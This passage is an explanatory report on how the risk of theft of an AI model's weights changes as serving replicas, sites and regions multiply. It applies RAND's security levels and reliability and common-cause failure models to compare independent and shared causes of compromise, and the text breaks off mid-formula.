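# How the risk of AI model weight theft changes as serving copies and sites multiply

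## Where copies of a model's weights are kept, and why one stolen copy is enough

A trained artificial intelligence (AI) model consists mostly of numbers called weights. For a large language model, the kind behind chatbots and coding agents, the weights can fill terabytes of storage. During training, the developer's computers adjust the weights repeatedly until the model gives good answers. After that the weights stay fixed, and the model answers a user by combining the user's text with the weights in a long series of multiplications and additions. Many developers of leading models sell access to them but keep the weights secret. These are called closed models.

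Keeping the weights secret protects a large investment. *Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024) cites training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. Running a finished model is cheap by comparison, at under half a US cent per thousand tokens (words or pieces of words), according to RAND. A thief who has the weights pays to run the model but not to train it. The thief also needs the architecture, the plan of how the weights fit together, but that is harder to keep secret and the thief might be able to infer it from the weights.

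### Replicas, nodes, sites and regions

Serving a model to the public takes many copies of its weights. Each complete working copy, called a replica, is loaded on one or more machines and can handle only so many requests at once, so more users require more replicas. The largest models can be too big for the fast memory of a single server, or node, so operators often split a replica across several nodes, each of which holds part of the weights.

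A site is one data centre building or campus that holds at least one replica. A region is a cloud provider's group of nearby sites, usually within one country. A model's fleet is all the nodes and sites that serve it.

The move from training to serving changes who has physical access to the weights. *CloakLM* (Jain, Go and Mahajan, 2026) describes weights in training as constantly changing and held in a small number of tightly managed clusters. For serving, the owner copies the finished weights, and the copies stay in memory for long periods, often on rented machines. The owner still controls the software on a rented machine, but somebody else controls the building, the servers and the cabling.

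Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, a closed model released in June 2026, is an example of how widely a fleet can spread. Customers can reach it through Google Cloud, Amazon Web Services (AWS) and, as Asianet Newsable reported at the launch, Microsoft's Foundry. Yun (2026) announced that it was available on Bedrock, the AWS service for renting models, in two regions, Northern Virginia and Stockholm. Three weeks later, Classmethod's *Testing the Resumed "Claude Fable 5" on Amazon Bedrock* (2026) listed at least five regions.

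The count for the next version looks much larger. AWS's *Claude Fable 5.1*, the reference page for the model that followed in September, lists 33 commercial regions, from Cape Town to Taipei, and two more in GovCloud, a separate cloud for US government and regulated customers. Customers can call the model from all 35 regions, but the weights may not be kept in all of them, because AWS passes requests between regions. Under its US routing option, a request from Northern Virginia may run there, in Ohio or in Oregon, and a request from Calgary may run in Calgary or in any of those three. Outside the United States and Canada, AWS offers Fable 5.1 only with global routing, which can send a request anywhere in the world, and the page doesn't list the destinations. An outsider can therefore hardly tell how many copies of the weights there are.

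The company that bills customers may also differ from the one that runs the machines. Claude Platform on AWS, which AWS (2026) launched in May, charges customers through their AWS accounts, but Anthropic operates it and processes their data outside AWS's security boundary.

Some closed models also run in buildings that belong to customers. Google sells its Gemini models this way through Google Distributed Cloud. *New innovations in Google Distributed Cloud* (Sambi, 2026) describes a connected version, which runs on the customer's own hardware with software that Google manages, and an air-gapped version, which runs on Google-supplied hardware with no link to outside networks. Installations range from a single server to hundreds of racks (Shirodkar, 2025). Another company, Cirrascale, hosts Gemini for its own clients on the same basis. AWS has a comparable product, AI Factories, in which the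 customer provides the space and power and AWS installs and manages the equipment (AWS, 2025). These products appeal to governments and regulated firms that want their data to stay on their own premises, mostly for legal and political reasons.

Each of these facilities that holds a copy of the weights is one more site they could be stolen from. More such sites will probably follow in places with less protection. IAPS's *Accelerating AI Data Center Security* predicts that limits on energy and permits will push many new AI data centres outside the West, and that they will be especially vulnerable to attack there.

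### One copy is the whole secret

Every replica of a model version holds the same weights, so a thief who copies them from the smallest site gets the same model as one who copies them from the largest. The first theft ends the owner's exclusive control. A later theft by someone else still matters because it gives another party the model.

The owner cannot regain control of stolen weights. By 2024, RAND had counted at least one case, and arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its time leaked irreversibly. The press reports it cites concern a Meta model in 2023 and a Mistral model in early 2024. In *Security*, a talk on data centres and model weights, Thiergart (2025) points out that whoever steals the weights can also remove the developer's safety training.

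The owner of a model cannot take a stolen copy offline or add a new filter to it. Anthropic could do both with Fable 5 because it still had full control of the model. According to Classmethod, Amazon researchers reported a way around the model's safeguards, and the US government applied export controls. The service stopped on 12 June 2026 and was back by 1 July, after Anthropic trained a new filter that blocked the reported technique in more than 99% of cases. Even some lawful copies are partly outside the owner's control. Google says it cannot remotely shut down an air-gapped installation, according to DataCentreNews UK.

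Extra copies of a model's weights improve availability (keeping the service running) but can weaken confidentiality (keeping the weights secret). Suppose, for illustration, that each of two sites has a 1% chance of an outage on a given day and a 1% chance of having its copy stolen in a given year, and that events at the two sites are independent. The service goes down only when both sites do, so adding the second site cuts the daily chance of an outage from 1% to 0.01 × 0.01, or 0.01%. The weights are no longer secret if either copy is stolen, so the second site also raises the yearly chance of a theft from 1% to 1 − 0.99², or 1.99%.

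The calculation depends heavily on the sites being independent. If one stolen password opens both, the second site adds little to the chance of a leak, because anyone who can steal the weights from one can already steal them from the other.

### Compromise and theft

An intruder who can read the weights has not yet stolen them. Compromise means that an unauthorised party gains the ability to read the weights at some point in the fleet. Theft means that a usable copy leaves the owner's control. For the first to become the second, the data has to get out before the owner notices and stops it. The probability of theft is therefore a product:

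P(theft) = P(compromise) × P(undetected removal, given compromise)

If, for illustration, the probability of compromise is 4% and the probability of removal given compromise is one in four, the probability of theft is 1%. Intruders skilled enough to get in are probably better than average at getting data out, so using the removal figure for a typical intruder would underestimate the risk.

Model weights are hard to remove because they are so large. Nobody can memorise them or pass them on in conversation, as IAPS notes, and terabytes are hard to move without anyone noticing. Owners can make removal harder still by capping how much data may leave. In one of RAND's examples, a research server sends out no more than 400 kilobytes an hour. That is about 3.5 gigabytes a year, or about 0.35% of a one-terabyte model. Because a partial or lower-precision copy may still be useful, RAND advises owners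 to leave a wide margin and to treat the effective size as at most a tenth of the stored size. At a tenth, the server would still release only about 3.5% of the effective size in a year.

Such a tight cap suits a research server better than a replica that has to answer the public all day. Some experts RAND consulted thought output caps in general were extremely useful and compatible with normal work, while others thought they were ineffective and harmful to legitimate use.

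As a fleet grows, the risk that intruders break in and the risk that they remove the weights may change differently. A new site may give them another way in, but whether it also makes the weights easier to remove depends on whether the same caps and monitoring cover it.

Comparing fleets of different sizes also requires a unit of time. The annual probability of theft is the chance of at least one theft in a year. A hazard rate is the expected number of successful compromises per year from one source of risk, such as a single site. An illustrative steady rate of 0.02 means one compromise every fifty years on average, and a 1.98% chance of at least one in any given year. The rate and the probability are nearly equal at low values but diverge at high ones, because a probability cannot exceed one. At a steady rate of two compromises a year, the chance of at least one in a given year is about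 86%.

Two sources of risk are independent if learning about one doesn't change your estimate of the other. Hazard rates from independent sources can be added together, and this convenience can tempt people to assume independence where there is none.

### Attacker levels, security levels and the advice to centralise

Each of these probabilities depends on who is attacking. RAND's researchers interviewed 32 experts from government, the security industry and AI companies, and sorted attackers by their resources into five "operational capacity" categories, OC1 to OC5. Five security levels, SL1 to SL5, match these categories. A system at SL3, for example, can probably stop attackers up to OC3. SL5 is defined more cautiously, as a system that could plausibly be claimed to stop most OC5 operations. Each level has a list of security measures, several of which directly concern copies of the weights.

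| Level | Attackers it is meant to stop | Measures that concern copies of the weights |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs and untargeted mass attacks | Mostly in ordinary cloud data centres, with encryption and access logs |
| SL2 | Professional hackers making a moderate or untargeted effort | On servers only, never on laptops; the owner blocks non-compliant copies or searches for them |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders | A small number of centrally managed locations; several people, including a key executive, approve each new full copy |
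| SL4 | Standard operations by leading state-backed groups | Isolated storage, with hardware limits on outgoing data |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | A completely isolated network, except for copies in production use |

The higher levels also require more independent layers of security, from two at SL3 to eight at SL5. Thiergart guessed in May 2025 that most leading developers were between SL2 and SL3, with a few starting on SL4 and some well behind.

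Starting at SL2, RAND advises developers to bring all copies of the weights onto a limited number of systems with controlled access and monitoring. Its reason is that centralising is "a prerequisite for many other forms of security and control". A company cannot monitor copies it has lost track of. This is an argument against unrecorded copies, such as one that a researcher makes for convenience and forgets, and not a claim that risk rises in step with the number of well-run replicas. Even at SL3, a developer may copy the full weights to set up a new data centre if the right people approve and record it. The report sets no maximum number of sites.

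For weights in a commercial cloud, RAND recommends at SL3 a network dedicated to sensitive data, such as AWS GovCloud rather than standard AWS. Anthropic's Fable 5.1 is sold through both. That alone does not put Anthropic below SL3, since RAND offers its lists as benchmarks and expects companies to meet the same goals in different ways. But it shows how commercial demand conflicts with this advice.

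Two groups have since extended the framework. In a second RAND report, *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026) keep the original scale for weights, now called WSL, and add a parallel scale, ISL, for the ideas and techniques behind a model. They contrast weights, which a company can gather on a few guarded servers, with ideas, which are spread across code, documents, conversations and people's heads.

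The other extension concerns SL5, the top of the scale, which RAND judged out of reach in 2024. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), published as a first draft in March, sets out what SL5 would require in practice, with the aim of making it achievable by 2028 or 2029. Under the draft, all systems with direct access to the weights work inside a "Weight Enclave", and each enclave must sit within a single facility. A developer may have more than one enclave, but large transfers between them must travel on encrypted physical media. The design covers training and a company's internal use, on a network with no outside connections. It does not cover selling a model to the public from dozens of regions, and Thiergart had earlier listed whether serving a model could continue at SL5 at all as an open question.

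### Two answers to the question of numbers

Neither the original framework nor its extensions specify how much the chance of theft rises when a fleet grows from, say, ten sites to twenty, and there are two competing answers.

On one view, doubling the number of sites roughly doubles the risk of theft, at least while the risk is small. Each site has its own guards, technicians, wiring and local mistakes, so each adds its own hazard rate to the total. RAND's catalogue of 38 ways to attack a model's weights offers some support for this view. It lists the existence of additional, less secure copies, and RAND warns that a thief can use such a copy even if security is otherwise comprehensive.

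The other view is that most of the risk comes from what all the sites share: the keys that unlock the weights, the software that runs on every node, and the staff who can reach the whole fleet. A thief who compromises any one of these can take a copy from any site, so having twenty sites instead of ten adds little risk. The same catalogue also supports this view, since many of its entries concern credentials, access-control software, suppliers and employees, none of which a company has to duplicate when it opens a new site. Counting entries can't settle which view is right, because the count doesn't reflect how often each kind of attack succeeds.

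How a company should spend its money depends on whether theft risk grows in proportion to the number of sites or comes mainly from causes the sites share. If risk is proportional, each new region adds about as much risk as the last, and limiting the number of sites is itself a defence. If shared causes dominate, a company that closed half its sites would lose capacity and remain nearly as exposed, so it would do better to spend on securing its keys, its software and the people it trusts with them.

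## If each site can fail on its own: near-proportional growth and its limits

If every site adds its own risk, the chance of a compromise somewhere in the fleet follows from a short calculation. Suppose a model runs at n sites, each with the same probability p of a compromise in a given year, and suppose the sites are independent. One site gets through the year safely with probability 1 − p. Independent probabilities multiply, so two sites both get through with probability (1 − p)^2, and all n with probability (1 − p)^n. In every other case an intruder has compromised at least one site, and the chance of that is:

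P = 1 − (1 − p)^n

In engineering, a series system is one that fails as soon as any part fails. According to a reliability handbook from NAVSEA, the US Navy's ship-systems command, the German V-1 missile team built what was probably the first reliability model during the Second World War, by multiplying the parts' chances of survival to get the missile's. Because every part had to work, a missile made of many reliable parts could still be unreliable. A fleet of sites that hold the same weights is a series system for secrecy, because a theft from any one site exposes the weights.

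The table uses an illustrative p of 0.1% a year.

| Sites (n) | n × p | Chance of at least one compromise | Added by one more site (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1% | 1.0% | 0.099 |
| 100 | 10% | 9.5% | 0.090 |
| 1,000 | 100% | 63.2% | 0.037 |
| 2,000 | 200% | 86.5% | 0.014 |

Up to about 100 sites, the answer is close to n × p, so doubling the fleet nearly doubles the risk. Multiplying out the formula shows why:

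P = np − [n(n − 1)/2]p² + …

The term np adds up the sites' separate chances, so it counts a year with two compromises twice. The next term corrects for this, and with 100 sites it lowers the 10% estimate by about half a percentage point. The correction is small while np is small. In relative terms, np overstates the risk by about 5% when np is 0.1 and about 10% when np is 0.2, but by 58% when np reaches 1.

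The curve therefore flattens as np approaches 1, so the number of sites at which it flattens depends on p. At an illustrative 5% per site, 35 sites would already have an 83% chance of at least one compromise a year. The flattening should not reassure the owner, because the expected number of compromises keeps rising in proportion to the number of sites. At 0.1% per site, it rises from one a year at 1,000 sites to two at 2,000. Another site adds little to P only because an intruder has probably already compromised at least one of the others.

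Risk adds up over years the same way it does over sites. If p stays constant, ten sites running for ten years carry the same risk as 100 sites running for one, about 9.5%. The formula also extends to theft if sites catch intruders independently of one another. If, for illustration, one in four compromises ends in theft, p falls to 0.025% and the yearly risk for 100 sites falls to about 2.5%.

### Nobody has measured p

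NIST's *Assessing Product Reliability*, a handbook chapter from the US standards institute, sets three conditions for using a series model. The components must fail independently, at least until the first failure. The system must fail when the first component does. The analyst must know how likely each component is to fail over time.

Model weights fit the condition about the first failure well, since every replica is a complete copy, but not the condition about known probabilities. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) found no confirmed, publicly documented theft of model weights as of December 2025, and the one or two leaks that RAND counted are too few to estimate a rate per site.

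Even a clean record would also leave the hazard rate uncertain. Suppose companies had run 100 sites for five years without a compromise, and would have noticed one. By a rule of thumb called the rule of three, the failure rate after N trials with no failures could still plausibly be as high as 3/N (at 95% confidence). Here N is 500 site-years, so the hazard rate could be as high as 0.6% a year per site. At that rate, 100 sites would have a 45% chance of at least one compromise in any given year. The formula is therefore more useful for showing how risk changes with n than for estimating how large the risk is.

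### One bad site can outweigh many good ones

Real sites are unlikely to share a single value of p. Jain and colleagues describe serving as spread over rented accelerators (the chips that run the model), shared data centres and other varied environments. For unequal sites the formula becomes:

P = 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₙ)

Hazard rates are easier to work with because they add when sites fail independently. If the sites have constant hazard rates λ₁ to λₙ, the chance that all of them stay safe for t years is e^(−(λ₁ + λ₂ + … + λₙ)t). Auburn University's *INSY 7380 Reference* includes the proof of this result as an exercise.

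In an illustrative fleet of 20 sites, nineteen have a hazard rate of 0.001 a year, and one, in a hastily fitted-out building, has a rate of 0.05. The rates add up to 0.069, which gives a 6.7% chance of at least one compromise in a year. The bad site contributes 72% of the total, as much as fifty good ones would. Making the other nineteen sites perfectly secure would cut the yearly risk only to 4.9%, while reducing the bad site's rate to 0.001 would cut it to 2.0%.

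*Amdahl's Reliability Law* gives this weakest-link effect the same formula as Amdahl's law in computing, which says that the rest of a program limits the gain from speeding up one part. NASA's *Fault Tree Handbook with Aerospace Applications* (2002) reports a similar pattern in practice. In many past analyses that broke a system's risk into its causes, called basic events, fewer than 20% of these events contributed more than 90% of the risk. Those analyses covered faults in engineered systems, not data centres, but they are a reason to doubt that a fleet's risk is spread evenly.

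The mean hazard rate in the example, 0.00345, does not match the rate at any of the 20 sites. Closing the bad site would remove 72% of the total hazard and closing a good one would remove 1.4%, but an owner who relied on the mean would expect to remove 5% by closing any site. The mean is also a poor guide to how much hazard a new site would add, because that site may resemble the 19 good ones or the bad one.

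Using an average can also understate the total risk. Todinov (2023), in *Can system reliability be predicted from average component reliabilities?*, proves that it always does so for a series system whose independent parts differ. In one of his examples, three valves must all open, and their probabilities of opening are 96%, 86% and 31%. Using their average, 71%, gives a 36% chance that all three open, but the true figure is 26%. The error is large because one valve is so unreliable. At the low probabilities in the 20-site example, the average gives the right total to within about a tenth of a percentage point. For a well-protected fleet, then, the main harm of using an average is that money goes to the wrong sites.

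### Limits that hold whether or not sites are independent

Two limits on the total risk hold however the sites' fortunes are connected:

largest single pᵢ ≤ P ≤ p₁ + p₂ + … + pₙ

The risk to the fleet can't be lower than the risk at its worst site, because a compromise there is already a compromise of the fleet. It can't exceed the sum either, because the sum counts every bad year at least once and some of them several times. (If the sum is over 100%, the upper limit is 100%.)

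If each of 100 sites has a 0.1% chance of being compromised in a year, the chance that at least one is compromised lies between 0.1% and 10%. It is 0.1% if the same event always compromises every site, and 10% if no two sites are ever compromised in the same year, which could happen if the owner responded to any break-in by securing the other sites at once. If the sites are independent, the chance is 9.5%, close to the maximum. So when p at each site is fixed and small, assuming independence is close to assuming the worst case, and it overstates the chance of a compromise if sites share causes of failure. For backup systems, where harm occurs only if every copy fails, assuming independence understates the risk when copies share causes of failure.

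PTC's *Application Example for FTA Calculation Methods*, from a software company's manual, shows the same ordering on a small scale. Three combinations of faults, with probabilities of 10%, 5% and 6%, can each bring a system down. Adding the probabilities gives 21%, and treating the combinations as independent gives 19.63%. The exact answer is lower, at 18.55%, because some combinations share faults.

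The limits are closer together when one site accounts for most of the risk. In the 20-site fleet they are 4.9% and 6.8%, so whether sites fail independently makes little difference. It matters most in a large fleet of similar sites, where the upper limit is n times the lower one.

### What counts as one chance

So far n has been the number of sites, but someone could also use the number of nodes or regions. The choice can change the answer more than any plausible error in p. Suppose one administrator account can read the weights on all 1,000 nodes of a fleet, and a thief has an illustrative 0.1% chance of stealing its password in a year. Setting n to the number of nodes gives a 63% risk, but the correct figure is 0.1% because there is only one password to steal.

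NASA warns about this mistake in its advice on fault trees, diagrams that trace a failure back to its possible causes. If an analyst enters one event under two names, either of which is enough to cause the failure, the calculation counts that event twice. When nodes share a password, "password stolen, node 1" and "password stolen, node 2" are the same event. Counting by node is also a problem when an operator splits a replica across several nodes, because a break-in at one yields only part of the weights and so isn't enough to make the system fail.

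Regions are more separate in some respects. All Things Distributed's *Looking back at 10 years of compartmentalization at AWS* (2018) recounts that AWS considered running all its regions as one global network when it was designing its second region, in Ireland. It decided against this because errors could have spread from one region to another and caused large-scale outages. AWS therefore chose to separate its regions in order to keep services running.

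The same credentials can work across those boundaries. AWS customers set who may do what in a single control plane for all commercial regions, which sits in Northern Virginia and copies the settings to every region a customer has enabled. Each region checks requests on its own machinery, so it can keep working if the others fail, but all of them use the same copied settings. A thief who gained the power to change permissions in the control plane could therefore change them in every enabled region.

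A stolen AWS credential works only within its partition, a group of regions with its own identity system. AWS's *Partitions* lists three: the commercial regions, the regions in China and GovCloud. The 35 regions where AWS offers Fable 5.1 are in two of these, the commercial partition and GovCloud. With an illustrative 0.1% chance of credential theft per region, the total risk is 3.4%. With the same chance per partition, it is 0.2%. Even the two partitions may not fail independently if one employee holds passwords for both.

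The right unit to count depends on the kind of attack. For a burglary, it is the building, and for a stolen credential, it is everything the credential opens. An owner can apply the formula to each kind with its own n, but a single n for the whole fleet will be wrong for most kinds of attack.

### Which risks are really local

Three risks look like good candidates for independence: configuration mistakes, lapses by guards and careless disposal of old equipment.

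A technician who leaves a network port open at one site has made a local mistake, which is little evidence of the same fault at other sites. But many configuration errors start in a template or written procedure that the owner uses everywhere. NASA's examples of common-cause failures include check valves that installers fitted backwards, and that stayed that way because nobody tested them afterwards, and several valves that maintenance staff left in the wrong position. In each example, the separate faults had a single origin. Configuration is a local risk only where people at the site do the work by hand or to their own design, which is more likely in a customer's own building than in a cloud provider's standard region.

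Guards are more likely to fail independently, because each site has different ones. A guard who falls asleep in Stockholm does not make the Cape Town site less secure. Their failures become less independent if one contractor trains the guards at many sites, or if one badge system opens all the doors. The same burglars may also target several sites. Rogelberg (2026), in *Thieves stole an Nvidia-branded truck filled with just 20,000 pounds of sand*, reports that organised criminals have been targeting shipments of valuable data-centre equipment. Those thefts involve freight, not machines that are serving a model, but a gang that learns how to rob one location can try the same method at others.

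Whether a disposal failure affects one site or many depends on who handles the disposal and what the equipment still holds. If each site wipes and scraps its own drives, a forgotten drive is a local failure. If one contractor collects from the whole fleet, or every site follows the same faulty wiping procedure, one failure can expose drives from many sites. A drive of encrypted weights is of little use to a thief without the key, but if all the sites share that key, the risk is no longer purely local, because a stolen key would unlock drives from any of them.

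Each of the three has a local part, which the formula describes. An owner should set p from the local part alone and use a separate common-cause model for what the sites share.

### What would refute independence

If sites fail independently, compromises should rarely come in groups, which can be checked against incident records. With 100 sites at 0.1% a year each, two or more should be compromised in the same year only about once in 215 years. Two compromises in one year would not be enough to rule out independence, because p might be higher than assumed. At 1% per site, independence predicts two or more in about a quarter of all years. Ten in one year would be much harder to reconcile with independence, since even at 1% per site that should happen less than once in a million years.

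An investigation that traces break-ins at several sites to one password shows directly that the break-ins are connected. A breach count that grows more slowly than the number of sites would be weaker evidence of a connection, since owners with many sites may also make each site safer.

Owners can test whether their sites fail independently before a theft occurs. Auditors could check whether the same weakness tends to appear at different sites at the same time. For illustration, if a given fault is present at any one site 5% of the time, two independent sites should both have it only 0.25% of the time. Finding it at both in 4% of checks would point to a shared origin. An owner could also hire testers, give them an administrator's access at one site and see how many others they can reach. If they regularly reach the whole fleet, it amounts to a single independent site for an attacker with that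 access.

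## When sites share a cause of failure

Most fleets probably fall between having fully independent sites and having sites that all open with one password. A common cause is one event, such as the theft of a key or the discovery of a software flaw, that exposes several sites at once. The sites it exposes form a common-cause group.

Nuclear engineers have studied common causes of failure for about fifty years. A plant has spare pumps and emergency generators in case one fails, but the spares are useless if a single fault disables them all. Rausand and Lundteigen, in the lecture slides *Common Cause Failures (CCFs)*, divide each common cause into a root cause and a coupling factor. If a technician sets every pressure sensor in a plant wrongly, the root cause is the technician's mistake, and the coupling factor is that the same person set them all. Their other examples of coupling factors include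 shared software, procedures and maintenance staff, all of which data centres can also share.

### The beta factor

The simplest model of common causes dates from the mid-1970s and is still probably the most widely used. It divides a component's failure rate, λ, into a part that affects only that component and a part that it shares with the others in its group. The beta factor, β, is the shared fraction:

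λ = λ(own) + λ(shared)

β = λ(shared) / λ

Suppose each pump in a group fails once every 100 years on average, and β is 0.1. One in ten of each pump's failures then comes from a shared cause. In this model, a shared cause always disables the whole group, so all the pumps fail together about once every 1,000 years.

Joint failures are rare, so engineers often estimate β with a checklist. The checklist in IEC 61508, an international standard for safety electronics, has 37 questions about matters such as physical separation, training and the variety of equipment. It gives a β of 0.5% to 5% for units that process signals, and 1% to 10% for sensors and for devices that act on the signals, such as valves. An older checklist, from Humphreys in 1987, scores eight aspects of a system and gives a β from about 0.1%, for the best score on all eight, to 30%, for the worst. It gives operating procedures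 more weight than any other aspect, including physical separation.

These values are partly guesswork. Rausand and Lundteigen report criticism that the IEC scores seem somewhat arbitrary and are unexplained, and that β may not change when a designer improves on one or two questions.

### Alpha factors

Many shared causes disable some of a group but not all of it. The alpha-factor model allows for this by counting how many components each failure event disables. In a group of m components, α_k is the fraction of events that disable exactly k of them:

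α_k = n_k / (n₁ + n₂ + … + n_m)

Here n_k is the number of events that disabled exactly k components. The US nuclear regulator estimates these fractions from plant records. NRC's *Common Cause Component Modeling and Treatment of Cross-Unit Common-Cause Failures* lists the values for a group of four emergency diesel generators that fail while running:

| Generators that fail together | Share of failure events |
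|---|---|
| 1 | 98.7% |
| 2 | 0.706% |
| 3 | 0.455% |
| 4 | 0.154% |

Given these values, about 3.3% of any one generator's failures also involve at least one other generator, which is within the range of the IEC checklist. Only about a fifth of those joint failures disable all four generators, whereas the beta-factor model assumes that all of them do.

The values also depend on the cause and the equipment. In *Common-Cause Failure Parameter Estimates with Causal Alpha Factor Model*, Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2026) divide the US records into five groups of causes. Their starting estimates of the alpha factors for joint failures are two to three times the general average for environmental causes, and about half the average for faults inside a component. The estimates for strainers, which filter a plant's cooling water, are also two to three times the average. Debris can clog several strainers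 at once. For model weights, β should likewise differ between burglary and stolen credentials.

Coupling tends to weaken across organisational and physical boundaries. The NRC paper counts 341 common-cause events at US plants from 1989 to 2021, of which 74 disabled a whole group. Only ten affected similar equipment in more than one reactor unit at the same plant, though the researchers may have missed some because the database recorded each unit separately and they had to look for failures close together in time. Until there are better estimates, the paper advises analysts to multiply the alpha factors for joint failures by 0.1 when a group spans several units.

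Data are becoming scarce even in this industry. Ma and colleagues report that common-cause events fell from about 33 a year in 1997–2001 to about three a year in 2017–2020, and they expect the estimates to become harder to make.

### Shock models

Alpha factors describe the outcome of failure events, while shock models start with the events that cause the failures. In the binomial failure rate model, shocks arrive at random at an average rate of ν per year, and each shock disables each component independently with probability r. The chance that a shock disables all n components is rⁿ, and the chance that it disables at least one is 1 − (1 − r)ⁿ.

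In Rausand and Lundteigen's example with three components and an r of 0.2, a shock has a 0.8% chance of disabling all three and, by the second formula, a 48.8% chance of disabling at least one. Pandey's *Statistical Analysis of Common Cause Failure Data*, written for Canada's nuclear regulator, describes a later version of the model that adds "lethal" shocks, which always disable every component.

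For a fleet, a shock could be the discovery of a flaw in software that every site runs, and r would be the chance that a given site has not installed the fix when attackers arrive. Estimating ν is difficult because a shock that disables nothing usually leaves no record.

### Any site or every site

A plant loses its pumping only if every pump fails, while one compromised site is enough to expose the weights, so sharing has opposite effects on the two. If each site has a total yearly risk p, of which a fraction β is shared by the whole fleet, the chance of at least one compromise is:

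P = 1 − (1 − βp)(1 − (1 − β)p)ⁿ

The first bracket is the chance that the shared cause does not occur, and the second is the chance that a given site avoids a compromise of its own. The table compares two pumps with 50 sites, using an illustrative p of 1% for each pump and site.

| β | Chance that both pumps fail | Chance of a compromise at one or more of 50 sites |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.01% | 39.5% |
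| 0.1 | 0.11% | 36.4% |
| 0.5 | 0.50% | 22.6% |
| 0.9 | 0.90% | 5.7% |
| 1 | 1% | 1% |

As β rises from 0 to 1, the pumps become 100 times more likely to fail together, while the fleet's risk falls to about a fortieth of its initial value. The expected number of compromised sites is half a site a year in every row. More sharing lowers the fleet's risk because it concentrates those compromises in fewer years, and a year with 50 compromised sites is little worse for secrecy than a year with one.

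The same reasoning gives a general rule for the rate of incidents, where an incident is any event that compromises one or more sites:

incidents per year = (sum of the sites' hazard rates) / (average number of sites per incident)

The US diesel generators average 1.02 failures per event. If four sites were coupled to the same degree, they would have about 98% as many incidents as four independent sites, so treating them as independent would be a very good approximation.

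Pandey uses another set of diesel data in which joint failures are far more common. Of 32 events in groups of four generators, three disabled one generator, 19 disabled two, two disabled three and eight disabled all four. Each event disabled about 2.5 generators on average, so sites coupled this tightly would have about 41% as many incidents as independent ones. It is odd that there are so few single failures, and the data set may omit most of them.

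Pandey also fits four models to these data. All four models give almost exactly the same rate for at least one generator failing, about 1.1 × 10⁻⁵ per unit of time, but the binomial model's rate for all four generators failing is about 40% higher than the others'. So if an owner had a good count of past incidents, the choice between these models would hardly affect the estimated chance of a theft. It would matter more for a plant that depends on its last generator.

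Some standard defences also work differently for secrets than for equipment. To protect spare equipment, engineers try to remove coupling factors, for example by buying a second pump of a different design. If an owner of weights runs half the sites on different software, one flaw no longer exposes every site, but attackers can now steal the weights through a flaw in either system. Measures against root causes, such as better-made software, help protect both equipment and secrets because they reduce both shared and separate failures.

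The table keeps p fixed, so each row with more sharing also has less local risk. This matches an owner who replaces 50 local key stores with one central store that is no easier to steal from than each of them was. An owner who instead gives one administrator access to all 50 sites, and leaves every local weakness in place, raises the risk at every site. These results therefore don't mean that an owner should share as much as possible.

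### Layers of defence inside one site

Within a site, the pump calculation applies again. If an intruder has to get through several layers of defence, the site is safe as long as one of them holds. Suppose each layer has a chance f of failing against a given attack, and a fraction β of that chance comes from causes that defeat every layer. For k layers, the chance that all of them fail is approximately:

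βf + ((1 − β)f)ᵏ

With an illustrative f of 10%, four independent layers would all fail in 0.01% of attacks. If β is 0.1, all four would fail in about 1% of attacks, which is 100 times as often.

RAND requires more independent layers at each security level from SL3 upwards. Assuming the same 10% for every layer, the results are:

| Layers | Independent | β = 0.01 | β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 (SL3) | 1% | 1.08% | 1.8% |
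| 4 (SL4) | 0.01% | 0.11% | 1.01% |
| 8 (SL5) | 0.000001% | 0.10% | 1.00% |

With a β of 0.1, doubling the layers from four to eight barely reduces the risk, while keeping four layers and cutting β to 0.01 reduces it by about 90%. The benefit of SL5's extra layers therefore depends almost entirely on whether they are independent.

RAND defines a security layer as independent if the security team believes it would hold even after an attacker had completely undermined all the others. Reviewers test each layer separately, and if one fails, they treat the whole system as having failed. This is meant to keep the system secure when attackers occasionally have a zero-day, a software flaw that the defenders don't yet know about.

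The definition rules out a chain reaction, in which one layer's failure causes the next to fail. Testing each layer separately may not reveal a common cause of failure, though. Four layers could each pass their tests and still all accept commands from the same administrator's account. Testers who start with an administrator's access, as in the earlier test across sites, could find that weakness.

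Each layer of defence also reduces risk only on the route of attack it covers, so a site's total risk is the sum of the risks from each route. RAND warns that extra spending on defences against one category of attack, such as unauthorised code, does not make up for gaps in another, such as physical access.

These differences matter much more across a fleet. If weaknesses in the layers are local to each site, 50 sites that each have a 0.01% chance of compromise a year have a 0.5% chance that at least one is compromised. At 1% each, that chance rises to 39.5%, as in the earlier table. An owner would therefore want the layers within each site to have little in common, even if the sites share many systems.

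### A shared risk beneath the whole fleet

The beta-factor formula is useful for comparing fleets in which each site has the same total risk. It is awkward for deciding whether to open another site, because the shared risk is already there and the new site adds only its own. The floor model separates the two. Let c be the yearly chance of a compromise through something that all the sites share, and q the yearly chance from local causes at each site:

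P = 1 − (1 − c)(1 − q)ⁿ

The table uses an illustrative c of 5% and q of 0.02%.

| Sites (n) | Chance from local causes alone | Total chance (P) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.02% | 5.0% |
| 20 | 0.4% | 5.4% |
| 200 | 3.9% | 8.7% |
| 1,000 | 18.1% | 22.2% |

Going from 20 sites to 200 raises the risk by only about 60%. Closing sites can't bring the total risk below 5%, because that much comes from a cause of failure all the sites share.

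Local risk overtakes shared risk at roughly n = c/q, or 250 sites in this example. (The exact figure is 256, because a few years have more than one local compromise.) Well below that number, money is better spent on securing what the sites share. With 20 sites, halving c cuts the total risk from 5.4% to 2.9%, while closing half the sites cuts it only to 5.2%. With 1,000 sites, halving c cuts the total from 22.2% to 20.2%, while closing half the sites cuts it to 14.0%.

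The crossover depends on the sum of the local risks, so one bad site can bring it much closer. In the earlier example of 20 sites, one of them in a hastily fitted-out building, the local hazard rates added up to 0.069 a year. With a c of 5%, that fleet would already be past the crossover.

The example also assumes much tighter coupling than engineers find in machinery. At low risks, the shared fraction of each site's risk is c/(c + q), which here is 99.6%. For shared causes to contribute more than half of a fleet's risk, β has to satisfy:

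β > n / (n + 1)

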